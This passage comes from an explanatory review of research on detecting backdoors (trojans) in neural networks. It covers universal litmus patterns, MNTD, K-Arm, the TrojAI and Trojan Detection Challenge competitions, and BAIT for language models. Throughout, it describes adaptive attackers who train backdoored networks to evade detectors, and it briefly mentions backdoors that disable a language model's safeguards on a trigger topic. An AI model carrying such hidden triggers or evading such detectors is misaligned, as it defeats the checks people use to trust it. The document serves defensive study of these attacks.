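Zheng and colleagues also used public data from the first round of TrojAI. These networks classified artificial traffic signs into five classes, and the triggers were randomly generated polygons that worked on signs of every class. ULPs had an AUC of 0.62 on ResNets and 0.63 on DenseNets, an architecture in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. The topological method had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.69. To save time, the researchers trained ULPs on a random sample of 500 networks instead of using all of them in every pass, which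 may have limited the detector's performance. But 500 is several times as many networks as in their own sets, and the AUC was still far below the original results.

### Backdoors without a patch

An attacker creates a semantic backdoor by teaching the network to place a whole category of unrelated images in the target class, for example by labelling pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The images need no added pattern. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer protection agency that secretly orders a network from a training company and checks it for such a backdoor. The agency supplies the training images and instructions, so it can train its own clean and backdoored networks for comparison.

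Berta and colleagues trained ULPs on 90 clean and 90 backdoored networks and tested them on 25 of each. ULPs scored 0.28 on Youden's J, which is the share of backdoored networks caught plus the share of clean networks passed, minus 1. Guessing gives 0 and a perfect detector gives 1. Because the test set had equal numbers of clean and backdoored networks, 0.28 corresponds to 64% accuracy, or 32 of the 50 networks. Their own method scored 0.72, which is 86% accuracy.

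Berta and colleagues gave ULPs a hard test. More than half of the backdoored networks came from an attacker trying to hide the backdoor from the researchers' own detector. The researchers used the ULP paper's recommended settings, but they note that ULPs normally need a much larger collection of networks. ULPs still did better than K-Arm and Ex-Ray, which were no better than guessing. Those two detectors are based on trigger inversion, and there was no small trigger for them to find.

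Berta and colleagues also noticed that many backdoored networks tended to assign all kinds of unrelated images to the target class, including images that were not part of the backdoor. This fits Yu and colleagues' explanation that a backdoor enlarges or distorts the target class's region. A detector that looks for such a distortion could have some success even when the backdoor has no patch.

Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs only on small patches, the kind of trigger used in training, but the training and test triggers had no pattern in common. Berta and colleagues therefore misdescribe the original experiments when they add, "out of fairness", that ULPs assume the same trigger pattern in the training and test models. In the semantic test, the training models did contain semantic backdoors, so the detector had examples of that kind of attack, though not many.

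### Attackers who know the detector

Kolouri and colleagues tested ULPs against an adaptive attacker with full access to the patterns and their classifier. The attacker penalized the backdoored network during training whenever the detector flagged it as suspicious, and the resulting networks evaded detection.

Kolouri and colleagues reply that attackers often won't be able to get this much access. They also plotted the networks' responses to ten ULPs and found that clean networks, ordinary backdoored networks and adaptively backdoored networks were still easy to tell apart. They conclude that a more complex classifier, or more variation in the training models, could make the detector harder to fool.

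The plot shows that the attack left traces, but a defender would need examples of adaptively backdoored networks to learn what those traces look like. The attacker could then train a new network to evade the improved detector. Kolouri and colleagues did not build that detector and left the problem to future work.

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), a similar detector from the same year, has a defence against this kind of attacker. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* describes it as a meta-classifier, a classifier that classifies other models. MNTD learns its test inputs, called queries, much as the ULP method does, and differs mainly in its training models. It draws the attack for each backdoored training model at random from a broad distribution, rather than using ten fixed triggers. In this approach, called "jumbo learning", the triggers vary in pattern, size and transparency,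 so the detector is less likely to depend on one kind.

With ten queries, MNTD had an average AUC of 97% across image, speech, text and tabular data tasks. The defender's training models needed only 2% as much data as the attacker's. MNTD also did well against types of attack outside its training distribution. But training on varied attacks does not prepare a detector for new architectures. When Yang and colleagues tested MNTD on traffic-sign networks with patch triggers, its AUC was 0.87 to 0.97 on the architectures it had trained on and 0.52 to 0.57 on new ones.

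To resist adaptive attackers, the defender chooses part of the MNTD detector at random just before inspecting a network, then tunes the rest to work with it. An attacker who knows the whole procedure still cannot know the random part in advance, and so cannot train a network to pass that exact detector. This version had an AUC of about 0.90 against attackers who knew the system, and was slightly worse than the standard version against ordinary attacks. The randomness appears to matter a great deal, because when Yang and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who knew every parameter of the detector, its AUC on individual architectures fell to between about 0.4 and 0.6.

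In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved a theoretical limit on any detector of this kind. If secure digital signatures exist, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of a network's outputs can find, because triggering it requires a valid signature that only the attacker can produce.

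## Trojan-detection competitions and what they showed

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers who chose the networks and were promoting their own detector. In TrojAI, by contrast, IARPA paid research teams to build detectors, and a separate test team made the networks and scored the detectors on a server at NIST. The program's aim, according to its web page, *TrojAI*, is software that can quickly and accurately detect backdoors in finished AI systems before deployment.

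### How TrojAI tested detectors

The program started in 2020, after the call for proposals in 2019, and ran as a series of rounds. For each round, the test team trained a new collection of networks, about half of them backdoored, and usually divided the collection into three sets. The test team published the training models with their labels so that participating teams could develop detectors on them. The test models stayed on the NIST server and determined the scores on a public leaderboard. The holdout models, also secret, showed whether a team had tuned its detector to the test models by submitting repeatedly. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models.

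A detector had to run on the server without an internet connection or human supervision. Reese and colleagues explain that teams did not receive the test models because people could then have solved the problem by hand, and the program's goal was automatic inspection. Researchers outside the program could also enter.

In the early rounds, the target was a cross-entropy loss of about 0.347, half the loss from answering 50% for every model. A detector would just have reached it by giving every model's true label a probability of 71%. Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes so heavily that teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and some detectors in the third round answered only 0.1 or 0.9. Such a detector can misclassify about 11% of the models and still meet the target. If it made the same mistakes but answered 0.001 or 0.999, its loss would be about 0.76, worse than always answering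 50%. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, so the program eventually made AUC its main measure.

### ULPs in the first round

*Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested ULPs on the hidden models of the first round as a comparison for K-Arm, the team's own trigger-inversion method. TrojAI partly funded K-Arm's development.

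K-Arm is a faster method related to Neural Cleanse. It considers a trigger search for each target class and each ordered pair of source and target classes, 625 in all for a network with 25 classes. K-Arm runs each search briefly, then spends most of its time on those where the trigger is already small or is shrinking fast. About 30% of the time it picks a search at random, in case the search for the true target progressed slowly at first. The name comes from the problem of a gambler who must decide which of K slot machines to play.

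The table gives the results on the 100 test models. ABS, another detector, raises the activity of individual neurons to see whether any of them forces the network towards one answer.

| Detector | AUC | Cross-entropy loss | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULPs | 0.59 | 1.18 | 0.1 |
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.64 | 523 |
| K-Arm | 0.91 | 0.30 | 290 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 | – |

Neural Cleanse did not finish checking all 100 models within the 24-hour limit for the full set. ULPs were 2,900 times as fast as K-Arm, excluding training time, but they were only slightly better than chance at ranking backdoored models above clean ones. Zheng and colleagues' AUCs on public models from the same round were only a little higher.

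The loss of 1.18 is worse than the loss from always predicting 50%, because the detector was often confident and wrong. A detector that always assigned 95% probability to its answer and was correct on about 62% of the models would have the same loss. More cautious probabilities would have removed most of the excess loss, but they could not have brought ULPs near the target. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, the lowest possible loss at an AUC of 0.59 is about 0.68.

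Shen and colleagues suggest that ULPs did badly partly because the classes varied between models. In TrojAI's first round, each network recognized five traffic signs, but not always the same five, whereas the ULP classifier needs every network to have the same classes in the same order.

Shen and colleagues also suspect that the detector overfitted because the triggers had few features in common. The triggers were polygons with three to 12 sides and a random colour, and they covered between 2% and 24% of the sign, so they varied more than the small squares in the ULP paper. Shen and colleagues did not test either explanation. The mixture of three architectures may also have contributed, since ULPs performed much worse on such mixtures in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

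Shen and colleagues made only a limited attempt to get the best performance from ULPs. They used 500 of the 1,000 training models and do not report how many patterns they optimized. They did not run ULPs on later rounds, saying that the method could not handle the variation in model structure. The second round had 23 architectures and between five and 25 classes per model, so the networks would not all have produced the same number of logits.

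K-Arm's first step may help explain why ULPs work. Before searching for triggers, K-Arm runs clean images through the network and drops target classes whose logits are rarely among the highest. Shen and colleagues found that an attacker's target class tends to have a raised logit even when no trigger is present. They attribute this to the doctored training images, which still contain the features of their original classes, so the network learns to associate those features with the target class as well. This fits Yu and colleagues' evidence that a backdoor can leave a trace even without the trigger. On ImageNet networks, the check cut the number of candidate targets from 1,000 to about 20 without lowering accuracy. For one backdoored network, however, it discarded the correct pair of classes.

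An attacker can suppress this trace, but doing so makes the network less accurate on its normal task. Shen and colleagues penalized high target logits while training backdoored CIFAR10 networks. With a strong penalty, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, and the networks' accuracy on their normal task fell from 80% to 66%.

### More kinds of model, fewer examples

TrojAI moved on to text classifiers in March 2021, and later to object detectors, malware detectors and agents trained by reinforcement learning. Large language models followed in April 2024. In 2022, IARPA extended the program to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

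The test team also reduced the number of training models to encourage detectors that did not depend on many examples. The number fell from 1,000 in the first round to 120 in a 2023 round on question answering and 12 in the first language-model round. With so few training models, a ULP detector would have performed poorly even if its classifier could have handled the new kinds of output.

The teams mostly used weight analysis or trigger inversion. In a typical weight analysis, a team calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average, the maximum and the singular values, and trains a classifier on them using labelled models. The detector then works without test images and without running the network. One team's version had AUCs of 0.99 on simple reinforcement-learning agents and two sets of malware detectors, but only 0.75 on the February 2023 object detectors.

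Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on small models and became less effective as models grew, because a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny weight changes. It also worked better when every model started from the same public network than when models were trained from random weights, because the detector could subtract the public network's weights and examine the difference.

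Trigger inversion took more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition, according to Reese and colleagues. A Purdue University team used it to get AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 in the first four image rounds and 0.92 to 0.94 in the next five rounds, which were all on text. It works less well when a trigger is large or varies from one input to another. It can also be too slow to be practical. Existing scanners such as ABS and Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours for one object detector, but TrojAI allowed ten minutes, so the Purdue team had to design a narrower search.

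The two object-detection rounds suggest that meta-classifiers, which learn from labelled models, work better when the networks are less varied. The August 2022 round had only two architectures and one dataset, which Reese and colleagues say favoured meta-classifiers. The February 2023 round had several datasets and more architectures, and the Purdue team's trigger inversion led the next best entry by a wide margin, with an AUC of 0.93.

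### Overfitting in the leaderboard entries

The test team ran detectors submitted to the second, third and fourth image rounds on models from the other two rounds to measure how specialized the detectors had become. Most did much worse than on their own round's models. One team's entries did well on the third round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth. Another team's later entries did better on models from earlier rounds, so some progress was possible, but all three rounds involved the same basic task of classifying artificial traffic signs.

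The test team also found overfitting within a round. In the fourth round, three early entries from one team did very well on the training models but poorly on the hidden ones. That team's next entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. Scores on the test and holdout models were similar in the cases examined, so the teams apparently did not exploit the leaderboard. Overfitting is therefore a danger for trained detectors in general, not only ULPs.

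### Natural trojans

A clean network can have a weakness that resembles a backdoor. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass, for example, it may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them without having tampered with the network. Natural trojans caused many false alarms, especially in trigger inversion.

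K-Arm searches for triggers in both directions to distinguish natural trojans from planted triggers. If two traffic signs look alike, a small patch can make the model classify the first as the second, and another small patch can usually do the reverse. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction. Adding this check raised K-Arm's AUC on the public models of the second round from 0.76 to 0.89, and by about 0.1 in each of the next two rounds. However, K-Arm can miss a real backdoor when the attacker picks source and target classes that look alike.

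A ULP detector doesn't recover a trigger, so it has none to check in this way. It can learn to classify networks with natural trojans as clean only if its clean training models include similar networks. Even then, "clean" means that nobody planted a backdoor, and the network may still be easy to exploit.

### Language models

In the April 2024 round, two teams had perfect AUCs on language models. One was the Purdue team, whose method, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary (a word or part of one) as the possible start of that output, adding it to a range of ordinary prompts and observing how the model continues. Backdoor training links the words of the chosen output so strongly that, once the first is in place, the model tends to produce the rest whatever the prompt was. BAIT flags the model if any token leads to such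 a fixed continuation.

The round had only 12 test models. If half were backdoored, a random ranking would have a 1 in 924 chance of being perfect, so the result was probably not luck. But the models were all versions of one Llama 2 model, and the result is weak evidence about detecting other kinds of backdoor. In wider tests on 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, but those backdoors also had a fixed target text.

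Reese and colleagues still consider trojan detection in large language models an unsolved problem. A trigger can be an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, and the hidden behaviour need not be a fixed sentence. Researchers have already planted backdoors that disable a model's safeguards when a topic such as computer science comes up. BAIT would have no single target text to find in such a model.

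### The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), a separate competition at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, focused on backdoors designed to evade detectors. TrojAI's test team had not set out to build backdoors of this kind. According to its website, the competition was meant to find out how hard such hidden behaviour is to detect, and it offered $50,000 in prizes. In the results paper, *The Trojan Detection Challenge*, Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) count 70 teams that made submissions.

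In the detection track, teams had to distinguish clean networks from backdoored ones. The organizers trained 3,000 networks for this track on digits, traffic signs and two collections of small photographs. In other tracks, teams received networks known to be backdoored and had to identify the target class or the trigger's shape and position. In the evasion track, teams built backdoored digit classifiers to fool existing detectors. The organizers then used one of the three best evasion methods to make 1,000 new digit classifiers, half of them backdoored, for a final round of detection.

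Mazeika and colleagues did not test ULPs, but they put them in the same family as MNTD, the closely related meta-classifier, which served as a baseline. These are the AUCs for detection:

| Detector | Detection track | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Winning entry | 0.9998 | 1.000 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.737 | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.634 | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.629 | 0.490 |

MNTD did no better than guessing in the final round. It had also failed against the winning entries in the evasion track, even though the organizers had retrained it on examples of the networks it had to detect, which is the usual remedy for a detector of this kind.

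The winning detectors in both rounds identified backdoored networks from their weights. The Exness team, which won the detection track, trained simple models on simple statistics from each layer. A team from Indiana University, one of two with a perfect score in the final round, applied a deep classifier to the weights. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that an attack that fools existing detectors may still fail against a new one. However, the competition favored the defenders, because the attackers had designed their backdoors to evade the baseline detectors and could not respond to the winning ones.

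Finding a backdoor was also much easier than locating its trigger. The best entry named the target class correctly for 98.6% of networks, but its predicted trigger areas overlapped the real ones by only 28.4% on average, where 100% is a perfect match.

Language models were the subject of a 2023 edition, which supplied some of the target texts for the tests of BAIT.

### Linear classification of weights

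Several of the successful weight detectors were complicated. In 2024, TrojAI researchers showed that a very simple one could often match them. Like a ULP detector, it learns from labelled clean and backdoored models, and its classifier also computes a weighted sum:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

Here p is the probability that the network is backdoored, and w and b are learned. In a ULP detector, x is the list of logits. In linear weight classification, x comes from the network's parameters, so there are no test images to optimize.

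A network can have millions of parameters and the defender may have only a few hundred labelled models, so the method first reduces the number of weights it uses. It picks the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored training models, then the 1,000 most informative weights within them. It also rescales the weights and, where the models were derived from the same known model, subtracts that model's weights.

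A further problem is that a weight in a given position may play different roles in different networks trained from random starting weights, because swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, doesn't change what a network does. The remedy is to sort the values within each block, so that the lists 0.3, −1.2, 0.8 and 0.8, 0.3, −1.2 both become −1.2, 0.3, 0.8. Sorting discards the positions of the weights but keeps their distribution.

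On networks from the 2022 challenge, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digits, from 0.71 to 1.00 for CIFAR10 and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs. The tests held out only about 25 networks per dataset at a time, so the exact figures are uncertain. Sorting made the results worse on TrojAI networks adapted from a common ancestor, where positions carry information. The next table lists the AUCs for those networks without sorting.

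| TrojAI round | Training models | Linear classification | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

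These results suggest that a supervised detector with a linear classifier can work with far fewer training models than the 800 or more that Kolouri and colleagues used. In the September 2022 round, the number of classes varied from ten to 120 across networks, which would have ruled out ULPs in their original form. However, linear weight classification failed on the varied object detectors of February 2023, where trigger inversion did well.

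Reading the weights also has drawbacks. The defender needs the network's file, which ULPs do not require. The classifier also works only on a particular architecture, because the parameters must line up. An attacker can try to disguise the weights, much as the evasion teams disguised their networks' responses. Like ULPs, the method does not recover the trigger. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen and then running trigger inversion on suspicious models, which could recover it.
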